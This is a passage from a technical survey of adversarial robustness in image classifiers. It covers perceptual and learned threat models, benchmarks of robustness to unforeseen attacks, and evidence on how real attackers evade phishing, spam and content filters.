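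LipSim's provable guarantees come with lower agreement with human judgements. The version with the widest margins matches human judgements on 82.9% of NIGHTS comparisons. It provably keeps the right answer on 66.4% at an L2 radius of 36/255 and on 23.5% at 108/255 (about 0.42). Both radii are tiny for full-sized photographs. The certificate also uses a pixel norm, the kind of distance LipSim was supposed to replace, so it doesn't cover a slightly shifted picture.

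Later work has weakened the tradeoff between robustness and agreement with human judgement. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They adversarially trained its image encoder within an L-infinity ball of radius 4/255 and based a distance on the angle between two of its outputs. The results on NIGHTS, with attacks on the reference picture, were as follows.

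| Distance | Agreement, unattacked | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, widest margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, adversarially trained | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% |
| The same, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

Here, adversarial training raised agreement with people by about five points, although it lowered the model's accuracy at classifying ordinary pictures, as it usually does. The suggested explanation for the increase is that the training suppresses features that small pixel changes can flip, which people don't use.

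The gains are smaller on the dataset used to develop LPIPS, which covers finer distortions. The adversarially trained CLIP matches human judgements on 74.1% of those comparisons, but on only 26.8% under the L-infinity attack, well below the 50% expected by chance. The comparisons in NIGHTS involve differences in pose, shape and number of objects, so a high score there doesn't show that a distance can separate visible changes from invisible ones.

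Some systems use these distances directly, which gives attackers a reason to target them. Some filters for unsafe images, for example, compare each new image with a labelled collection and copy the label of the closest match. Croce and colleagues attacked such a filter with changes of at most 8/255, assuming the attacker knows the network but not the collection. The share of unsafe images the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with an adversarially trained version. As with the copyright filter, a failure inside the norm ball is a real weakness in this kind of system.

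### Wasserstein balls

A distance can also take account of location without any neural network. In 2019 Eric Wong, Frank Schmidt and Zico Kolter proposed measuring a change by the Wasserstein distance, which treats the brightness of a picture as sand spread over a grid. The distance is the least work needed to rearrange one picture's sand into the other's, where work is the amount moved times how far it travels. If Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them, then

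W(x, x̃) = the smallest possible Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

provided that the movements out of each pixel add up to x and the movements into each pixel add up to x̃. Both pictures must contain the same total, so their values are first scaled to add up to 1.

Unlike the pixel norms, the Wasserstein distance is larger for the white rectangle painted in the black half than for the less conspicuous shift of the black-and-white edge. Moving the edge by one pixel shifts the white area's centre of mass by half a pixel, so the distance is 0.5. For the rectangle, about 6% of the brightness has to travel roughly 16 pixels, and the distance is at least 0.94.

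An attacker can adapt PGD to this ball, but the projection is much harder than in a norm ball because Π has about a million entries for an image of 1,024 pixels. Wong and colleagues approximated the projection with an iterative method and allowed brightness to move only within a small neighbourhood. At a radius of 0.1, which is enough to move a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 3% accuracy. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the attack to 76%.

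The method needs no training data, only a penalty for moving brightness between pixels. But a radius of 0.1 excludes even the moved edge, and shifting a whole digit by one pixel on a black background gives a distance of 1. The ball also excludes a slightly brighter copy of a photograph, because total brightness is fixed. Like the pixel norms, the distance doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so moving a short stroke may turn one digit into another at a smaller distance than a harmless shift of the whole digit.

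### Perturbation sets learned from paired data

Some changes are easier to photograph than to describe with a formula. For a new direction of light, for example, one can take pictures of the same room under different lamps. Wong and Kolter showed in 2020 how to turn such pairs into a perturbation set:

1. The developer collects pairs (x, x̃), in which x̃ shows the same thing as x after the change of interest.
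2. One network, the encoder, compresses each pair into a short list of numbers z, which describes how x̃ differs from x.
3. A second network, the generator g, learns to rebuild x̃ from x and z. Training also keeps the codes close to zero.
4. The perturbation set of a new picture x is everything the generator produces from small codes: { g(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

An attacker searches over z with ordinary PGD, and adversarial training works as before. The search is still limited to an L2 ball of radius ε, but moving z within the ball changes the lighting instead of adding grain. Developers can also use data to choose ε, by making it large enough to cover most of the pairs held out from training.

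Wong and Kolter applied the method to shifts and rotations, common image corruptions and changes in lighting. It needs many image pairs that differ only in the intended change. If objects also move between the two photographs, the generator may learn to move objects, and if the change sometimes alters the class, the set will include changes that do so. Kinds of change that are missing from the pairs will mostly be missing from the set. The generator's pictures are also approximations, so a model that withstands all of them may still fail on a real photograph taken in the same lighting.

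### Projected Displacement

The distances described so far need a trained network, a transport cost or paired photographs. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, a 2025 conference paper, use only the labelled pictures that a developer already has. They call a direction unsafe if going far enough in it changes the true class. A line from a picture of a rose hip to any picture of another class is such a direction. Their measure, Projected Displacement, depends on how far a change goes in unsafe directions, and it ignores the rest of the change. It works as follows:

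1. For each class, the developer picks 50 training pictures that represent it well.
2. For the picture x, each chosen picture x′ of a different class defines an unsafe direction u = (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂.
3. The developer measures how far the change δ moves x in that direction, written ⟨δ, u⟩. Movement away from x′ counts as zero.
4. The result is divided by half the distance to x′.
5. The largest value over all the chosen pictures is the threat of the change:

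threat(x, δ) = max over x′ of [ max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / ( ½ ‖x′ − x‖₂ ) ].

A change that goes halfway to a picture of another class therefore has a threat of at least 1. If x′ is 40 away from x, a change of length 20 straight towards x′ scores 20 / 20 = 1. A change of the same length at a right angle to that line, or in the opposite direction, scores 0 for that x′. The threat depends on the direction of δ and on the starting picture x, because each picture has its own unsafe directions.

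In one example, four changes to the rose hip picture all have L-infinity size 240/255, but stronger colours score 0.38, noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and a change that produces another class 3.16. The ranking is sensible, but the blurred picture still shows a rose hip and its score is above 1. In a larger test with 150 combinations of corruption and severity, a limit on either Projected Displacement or DreamSim could include most of the corruptions and exclude class changes, while a limit on L-infinity could not.

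That test is easier than the problem of invalid images because its class changes replace one photograph with a completely different one, while an attacker can change the class by altering a small part of a picture. Tramèr and colleagues turn a photograph of a goldfinch into one of a pineapple with an L2 change of 19. The threat of that change can reach 1 only if one of the chosen pictures of another class lies within 38 of the goldfinch photograph. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and at that distance the threat is at most 0.29. The paper proves that an ideal version of the measure, built from the true class boundaries, gives every class change a threat of at least 1. The practical version uses only a sample of pictures, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

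Projected Displacement has a practical advantage over LPIPS because its perturbation set is convex with flat sides, so an attacker can project onto it efficiently. Developers can also adapt it to a task, for example by ignoring the background or by giving less weight to confusion between two breeds of dog. But it needs labelled examples of every class, and it compares pictures pixel by pixel, so an example of a cat in one position is little help in judging a picture of a cat in another.

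Muthukumar and colleagues also tested six ImageNet models from RobustBench. The best had 25% accuracy against changes within an L-infinity ball of radius 16/255, and 32% when the changes also had to stay within a threat limit. Some rise was to be expected, because the extra limit gives the attacker fewer options. The attacks also searched the L-infinity ball first and then projected the result onto the smaller set. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for that set would probably succeed more often.

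### Constraints from image generators

A generator can also replace the distance from a starting picture. In 2018 Yang Song and colleagues used a network that produces pictures of a requested class from a random code. They searched for codes that made a classifier assign the picture to a different class, and asked people whether the pictures still showed the requested class. This method allows any picture the generator can make, even if it is far from every photograph in the dataset.

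Diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise in many steps, make this approach work on more varied photographs. Haotian Xue and colleagues combined one with PGD in 2023. In each round, the attacker adds noise to the current picture and cleans it with the diffusion model. The attacker then calculates the classifier's loss on the cleaned version and follows the gradient back through the cleaning steps. Changes that look like artificial grain tend to disappear in the cleaning, so the attack favours changes that resemble natural detail. Xue and colleagues also kept an L-infinity limit to hold the result near the original.

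Such an attack needs a generator trained on the right kind of image and much more computation than PGD. A realistic result may still show the wrong object, such as a dog instead of an altered horse, so Song and colleagues needed human judges to check what the images showed. A realism constraint also excludes unnatural inputs that an attacker might use, such as a photograph with a thick border or a line drawn across it.

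## Robustness to changes the model was not trained against

Adversarial training makes a model more robust to changes within one perturbation set, whether a pixel norm or a learned distance defines that set. Attackers can choose changes outside the set, and cameras and weather produce others. High robustness within the set would be more useful if it carried over to these changes. In experiments, adversarial training improves robustness to some of them, has almost no effect on robustness to others, and occasionally leaves the model less robust than ordinary training does.

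### Rotations and shifts

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width, or 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Three numbers describe each change (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so the attacker can try all 775 combinations in a 31 × 5 × 5 grid and keep any that fools the model.

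| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst change on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

L-infinity training hardly helped on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it removed most of the ordinary network's resistance. The failures don't come from losing the edges of the image, because they also occurred when images were padded with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view.

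PGD is poor at finding the rotations and shifts that fool a network. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps over the angle and the two shifts left 62.7% accuracy, while ten random tries left 20.1% and a grid search left 2.8%. The gradient attack gets stuck because the loss has many small peaks as the angle and position vary. A developer who tested only with gradients would have overstated the network's robustness by about 60 points.

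Training directly on rotations and shifts works better than relying on robustness to transfer from other training. Engstrom and colleagues tried ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trained on the one the model handled worst, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy on the grid rose to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, with no drop in accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Training on slightly wider ranges and taking a majority vote over several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 82%. But when an attacker added L-infinity changes to the rotations, the total drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone.

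### Conflicts between kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no model can resist two kinds of change at once. In their example, an input of class y, which is +1 or −1, has these features:

- x₀ equals y with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise.
- x₁ to x_d are random with standard deviation 1, but their average leans towards y by η = α/√d.

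In Tramèr and colleagues' two-class example, the weak features together predict the class well. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, their sum has the right sign about 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity change of 2η, here 0.04, is enough to reverse every weak feature's correlation with the class, and an L1 change of 2 is enough to flip x₀.

Suppose the attacker reverses the weak features of an input of class +1, so that x₀ still points to +1 but the weak features lean towards −1. Flipping x₀ on an input of class −1 produces the same combination. The two altered inputs follow exactly the same distribution but belong to different classes, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. A model's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

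A related proof covers L-infinity changes and rotations. It works because a rotation can hide x₀ among the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the data in these proofs is far simpler than photographs. The proofs show that a conflict can be unavoidable, but only experiments can measure its size on photographs.

### Training against several attacks

The obvious remedy is to attack each training image in every way the developer knows. Tramèr and Boneh did this and trained either on all the attacked versions of each image or only on the one with the highest loss. For CIFAR-10, they used an L-infinity radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 7.84.

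A model trained only on L-infinity attacks withstood both L-infinity and L1 attacks on 16.4% of test pictures. A model trained only on L1 attacks withstood both on 53.1%, so robustness carried over well from L1 to L-infinity. The best model trained on both reached 61.1%. If the two kinds of robustness did not conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the lower of the two single-attack models' scores against their own attacks. In most of the experiments, models covering several kinds of change scored 5 to 10 points lower than a model trained on just one.

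The method failed on MNIST, where the researchers trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. The network learned to ignore pixel brightness below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an L-infinity change of up to 0.3 has no effect on them. An L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past this threshold, but the gradient is zero below it. Training against PGD, which relies on gradients, had therefore favored a network with masked gradients. Attacks that don't use gradients lowered its accuracy to 52%.

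A model that resists each attack separately may still fail against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split one budget between L-infinity noise and a rotation with a shift. A CIFAR-10 model classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could use either one alone, but only 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 noise lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

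The compute needed to train against several attacks grows in proportion to their number. Later methods mostly cover several norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), Maini, Wong and Kolter combine the norms in a single attack, which tries a step for each norm in every round and continues from the result with the highest loss. Croce and Hein proved in 2020 that a model robust to both L1 and L-infinity changes is also robust to changes in every L-p norm in between, at a radius that depends on the L1 and L-infinity radii. Such guarantees of transfer are rare, and this one doesn't extend to rotations or snow.

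### ImageNet-UA

Two or three attacks are a small sample of what a model may face. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) presents nineteen attacks outside the L-p family, eighteen of them new, and a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Developers are not allowed to train on the attacks used in the test.

Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that takes an image x and a list of parameters δ. In the Snow attack, the parameters set the intensity of individual snowflakes. Wood overlays wavy wood-grain rings, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, and Elastic bends the image. PGD searches for the parameters that most increase the model's loss within ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, so the norm ball limits the parameters, as in the sets learned from paired photographs.

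The score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight of the attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) × Σ accuracy under attack A at strength ε_A.

The other core attacks are JPEG (changes to the compressed data), Glitch (shifted colour bands), Pixel (coarser resolution) and Gabor (patterned noise). The researchers chose a medium attack strength and ran a human study to check that the pictures kept their meaning. Because UA2 is an average across attacks, a model can score well while failing almost completely against one of them.

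| Model and training | Unaltered | L-infinity 4/255 | UA2 | JPEG | Wood | Snow | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 23.9% | 15.6% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 19.4% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 39.0% | 47.9% | 30.2% | 2.5% |
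| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 39.7% | 14.2% | 46.2% |

Norm-ball training transfers to some of these attacks. It raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under Wood and Snow by more than 10 points, whichever norm the developers used, but barely improved its accuracy under Kaleidoscope.

A model can also score well without norm-ball robustness. The ordinary ConvNeXt-V2 has no L-infinity robustness but comes within about three points of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabeled photographs, has the highest UA2 in the table. (Its L-infinity robustness is uncertain because another table in the paper gives a different figure, 27.7%.) The two kinds of robustness are correlated across all the models tested, but measuring one is a poor substitute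 for measuring the other.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training because it raised the ResNet-50's score to 13.9%, while L-infinity training raised it to only 10.0%. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity model averages 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%.

Several additions to norm-ball training raised scores. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L-infinity training at 4/255 scored 37.3%. Combining it with PixMix, which blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals, raised the score to 45.1% and improved accuracy on unaltered pictures. A method for training on several norms scored 51.1%, but L-infinity training with a large set of generated pictures scored about the same (51.5%). On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual adversarial training raised the score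 from 22.6% to 26.2%.

### Random corruptions and natural changes

Most images that a deployed classifier gets wrong do not come from an attacker. A test can apply noise, blur or fog at random instead of searching for the worst case. ImageNet-C, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, is the usual collection of such corruptions. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks without optimising them, models performed much as they did on ImageNet-C, but optimising the attacks gave results more like those of L-p attacks.

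The two kinds of test are still related. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors on noisy pictures and small adversarial changes are two forms of the same weakness. Simple geometry shows why. Take a picture near a flat boundary between two classes, and add random noise of standard deviation σ to every value. If the model errs on a share μ of the noisy copies, the L2 distance to the boundary is

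distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the model errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture. The boundary is then only 0.23 away, although a typical noisy copy lies about 5.5 from the original. To push the boundary out to the usual L2 radius of 0.5, the model would have to err on fewer than one noisy copy in three million.

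Treating the decision boundary as flat is an approximation, since real boundaries can curve, but it explains how a model can seem reliable in noise and still have adversarial examples close by. Gilmer et al. conclude that work on adversarial robustness should also improve performance on realistic corruptions, and they propose measuring error in noise as a test that is practical to run on any defence. Unlike an attack's success rate, the error rate in noise doesn't depend on how well someone searched for adversarial examples.

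Artificial corruptions are a stand-in for changes in real data, such as a newly collected set of photographs or successive frames of a video. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Because more accurate models tend to do better everywhere, they asked whether each model did better on the new data than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often gave little or no advantage on natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but it left most of the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the new data.

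### Images on which robust models disagree

Another test outside the ball is whether robust models place the boundary between two classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures designed so that robust models would classify them differently. They used four ImageNet classifiers of different designs, all adversarially trained at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, with AutoAttack accuracy from 42.2% to 62.3%.

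To make a picture, the researchers gave two models different target classes, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. A search program adjusted the input of BigGAN, a pretrained image generator, to minimise

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first model gives class A for picture x, and f₂(B | x) is the probability that the second gives class B. The sum is close to zero only if both models are confident in their conflicting answers. Because the search covered the generator's inputs and not individual pixels, the pictures contained object-like shapes instead of meaningless noise.

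The six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of target classes gave 336 combinations. The researchers ran the search at least eight times for each combination and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, 1,008 in all. Sixty online participants then labelled 168 pictures each, so ten people judged each picture. Participants chose between the two target classes without a time limit and reported how sure they were.

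Reznik and colleagues scored each model on the pictures that targeted it. The model's answer matched an individual participant's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other nine participants matched that choice 85.0–86.8% of the time. Agreement between models and people stayed near 50% even on pictures that all ten participants labelled the same way.

The method of choosing pictures largely determines the first of these figures. The two models always gave opposite answers, and participants had to pick one of those answers, so each choice agreed with exactly one model. The four models' agreement rates therefore had to average 50%, however closely the models resembled people on other pictures.

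The design still allowed individual models to score above or below that 50%. If one model had shared people's judgements, it would have scored far above 50% and its opponents far below. In the researchers' simulations of this case, the matching model reached 85.5–87.9%. The actual result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. It doesn't show that robust models agree with people only by chance on ordinary photographs, or how often such disagreements arise when no one searches for them.

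Models that the search did not target give a better estimate of the general gap between models and people. On pictures made with other pairs, the same four models agreed with people 64.6–72.0% of the time. Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same picture agreed 81.3% of the time. The seventeen models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they did not share an alternative to human judgement.

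The way the pictures were selected may still widen this gap. They exploited weaknesses of models trained at the same radius, and the seventeen models may share some of those weaknesses. No search targeted the participants, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people might have individual weaknesses that a similar search would expose.

Among the seventeen models, those with higher adversarial accuracy did not agree more closely with people, although with so few models the study could have detected only a strong relationship. It included no undefended networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brought the models closer to people. Earlier work suggests that it can. When Tal Golan and colleagues used a similar method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2020, people's judgments mostly matched the robust model's rather than a non-robust one's. Gaziv and colleagues' altered animal pictures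 also showed that robust networks respond to some of the same features as people. Norm-ball training constrains a model only near its training pictures, so these earlier results don't contradict the result from the seventeen models.

### A penalty for changeable features

A developer who doesn't know the next attack could try to make the model's internal features less changeable in general. In 2022 Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, derived a bound that supports this approach. Let S be the perturbation set used in training and T a larger set that contains it. The model consists of a feature extractor h and a final classifier. The variation of h over a set N is

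V(h, N) = the average, over inputs x, of the maximum ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ for x₁ and x₂ in N(x).

The argument goes as follows:

1. For each input, find the altered version with the highest loss in S and the one with the highest loss in T. Both lie in T.
2. Their features differ by no more than the largest difference anywhere in T.
3. If the final classifier's output changes by at most σ times the change in the features, and the loss by at most ρ times the change in the output, the two losses differ by at most ρσ times that largest difference.
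4. Averaging over inputs gives: loss on T − loss on S ≤ ρσ × V(h, T).

The developer can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T. The paper therefore assumes there is an increasing expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)). Reducing the variation over the known set S then lowers the bound on the variation over T. Such a function doesn't always exist. For example, if S contains only the unaltered picture, V(h, S) is zero for every model and gives no information about T.

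Dai and colleagues proved that the function exists for L-p balls when the features are linear, under a condition on the weights. For neural networks they only measured it, on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 models. Expanding an L-infinity ball to its union with an L2 ball barely increased the variation, but expanding the L2 ball to the same union could increase it by a factor of about 16. A bound that allows for such a large increase is loose, and they acknowledge that it may predict actual losses poorly.

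In training, they add the variation to the usual loss on attacked pictures:

minimise the average of [ max loss over S(x) + λ × max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ over S(x) ],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on L2 attacks of radius 0.5, the penalty raised accuracy against a bending attack from 0.76% to 34.40%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. For a model trained on L-infinity attacks, the share of pictures that withstood every attack in the test rose from 2.48% to 12.59%, at a cost of about ten points on unaltered pictures.

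The penalty also improves perceptual training's poor robustness within its own perturbation set. At the larger training limit, accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Kaufmann and colleagues found a smaller gain on attacks that neither method had trained on, from 26.2% to 29.5% on the ImageNet subset.

### Defences that change after deployment

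The remaining gaps are large enough that some researchers no longer expect one round of training to cover everything. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, argue that the field should move beyond single attacks and propose three directions. They describe each as a game in which the attacker and the defender know certain sets of changes at a given time:

- In simultaneous multiattack robustness, both know the same several sets, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments.
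- In unforeseen attack robustness, the attacker can make changes that the defender didn't plan for.
- In continual adaptive robustness, both sides learn of new attacks over time, and the defender can update the model.

Speed matters in the continual game. If an attack becomes known at time t and retraining takes time r, the old model stays exposed until t + r. A method that needs weeks of training may therefore protect a system less than a quick adjustment, even if it produces a slightly more robust model. The adjustment must also preserve robustness to earlier attacks, which networks may lose when trained on new ones. At the time, the closest existing method was a short round of extra training for new L-p attacks, and nobody knew how well it worked for other kinds of change.

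Wider tests also take a lot of computation. MultiRobustBench, a leaderboard for CIFAR-10, uses nine attacks at 20 strengths each, or 180 evaluations per model. It has covered only networks much smaller than those at the top of RobustBench.

*Position* (2024), a revised version of the argument, adds a harder case called adversarial resilience. The defender no longer learns how a new attack works and has only the altered images that reach the deployed system. Someone running an image filter would have to update it using only those images, because they couldn't generate more.

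## What attackers of deployed systems do

In nearly all the tests described so far, the attacker receives a picture and may change it only in limited ways. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether people who attack real products face such limits. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

### What an attacker is free to submit

Their taxonomy has five classes, from the strictest limit to none at all:

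- With an indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker starts from a given input and may change it only in ways that a person comparing the two versions can't detect.
- With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also starts from a given input, but may change it visibly as long as it still shows the same thing. Someone who wants to post a compromising photograph of a former partner has to get it past a filter, and the partner must remain recognisable.
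- With a non-suspicious input, the attacker may submit anything that looks normal to a human observer. A group of people banned from a site might try to get one member past its face-recognition cameras while guards check that every visitor's face is visible. Any disguise will do if the guards take it for a real face.
- With a content-constrained input, the attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload. A spam email has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to do its damage.
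- With an unconstrained input, the attacker may submit anything at all. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition can hold up whatever works.

Gilmer and colleagues found a plausible scenario for every class except indistinguishable perturbations, the class closest to the norm-ball game. They describe their scenarios as sketches and don't claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems.

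An attacker needs to make a changed input indistinguishable from the original only if someone who knows the original might notice the change and object. Viewers of a pirated boxing match want the attacker to succeed. Guards would object to a visitor's disguise, but they have never seen the visitor without it, so they compare the visitor with their idea of a normal face.

Hidden voice commands are an example of an attack where disguising the input may not help. Suppose an attacker plays a recording that sounds harmless to people but makes a home voice assistant buy something. The disguise helps only if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the purchase aloud, since the confirmation would alert the owner anyway.

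### Who chooses the starting point

In the L-p threat model, the attacker starts from an image drawn at random from the test set. Spammers who put their advertisements into images to avoid text filters compose the whole image themselves, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. A banned group trying to get past face-recognition cameras does start from real faces, but it can send whichever member the cameras are most likely to miss.

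An attacker who can choose which image to alter is much more likely to succeed. The record CIFAR-10 model withstands attack on 73.71% of randomly drawn images, so an attacker who can draw ten and use any one of them has about a 95% chance of success (1 − 0.7371¹⁰). The model also misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered images, so the attacker has a 48% chance of finding an error among the ten without altering any.

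Gilmer and colleagues found people trying to fool Not Hotdog for fun. Not Hotdog is a phone app that checks whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users posted pictures on Twitter of things that had fooled it, including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they didn't try to be subtle.

The standard rules also have the defender build one model, which the attacker then studies. A spam filter's developers can respond repeatedly, by collecting the messages that got through and retraining. Gilmer and colleagues praise an older project whose researchers noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and built a filter to cope with it. A determined spammer could still beat that filter, but it addressed what spammers were doing at the time.

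### The stop sign

Papers on adversarial examples often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. To do this with a subtle pattern, the attacker needs expertise in machine learning. The pattern must still work after printing, in changing light and from different viewing angles. It must also work on the car's system, which the attacker may never have seen.

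An attacker needs no expertise to knock over a stop sign, and the attack works in any light and from any direction. Putting a bag over the sign or covering it with a picture of another sign is nearly as easy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that signs also blow over in the wind, that some junctions are missing signs, and that shops sell T-shirts with speed limits printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this. If it can handle a missing stop sign safely, it also has some protection when its classifier misreads one. Making the classifier resist tiny changes may not be worth it if it then misses more ordinary signs.

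An attacker might prefer to put a sticker on a road sign rather than knock it down. A fallen sign endangers every driver, and someone will probably report it. A sticker that fools only automated cars could stay up longer and would suit an attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer. But the sticker wouldn't have to be invisible, since many road signs already have stickers and scratches. The best-known experimental attacks on stop signs used visible stickers.

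Two other common examples have a similar weakness. A driver might print a licence plate that traffic cameras misread, but a person may check the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate would stop that person from reading it too. A forger might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if a teller can see that the amount doesn't match the image.

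### Evidence from phishing and spam

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from what a sensible attacker would do, whereas *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of what attackers had done. Four of the six researchers on the paper worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and a machine-learning security firm.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

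They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate a known website to steal passwords. The detector, which used several image classifiers, processed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. For the 40 most commonly imitated sites, it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

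| What the phishers had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |

Some pages combined several tricks, and the rest used a few less common ones. Phishers have used methods like these for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. Most of the changes are easy to see, and none requires knowledge of the detector's weights.

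This is the best direct evidence on the question, but the sample is biased because it contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack would tend to make the detector confidently wrong, and such a page would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can tell from a finished page whether its maker used gradients or guessed. In the slides for their 2023 talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a user study that borrowed some of the 100 pages, treats them as examples of evasion strategies because its researchers couldn't run the company's detector and check what had confused it.

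Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients doesn't by itself show that they ignore small changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. Square Attack does this inside the norm ball. The blurred and missing logos are better evidence that attackers ignore small changes.

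Facebook's defence against spam shows why an attack on a single model may achieve little. A spammer who wants to post a prohibited picture has to get past four layers:

1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots. It also stops attackers who send many quick queries to learn how the system responds.
2. The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
3. The activity layer looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, for instance by posting too fast.
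4. The application layer examines the content itself, with classifiers for things like nudity and hate speech.

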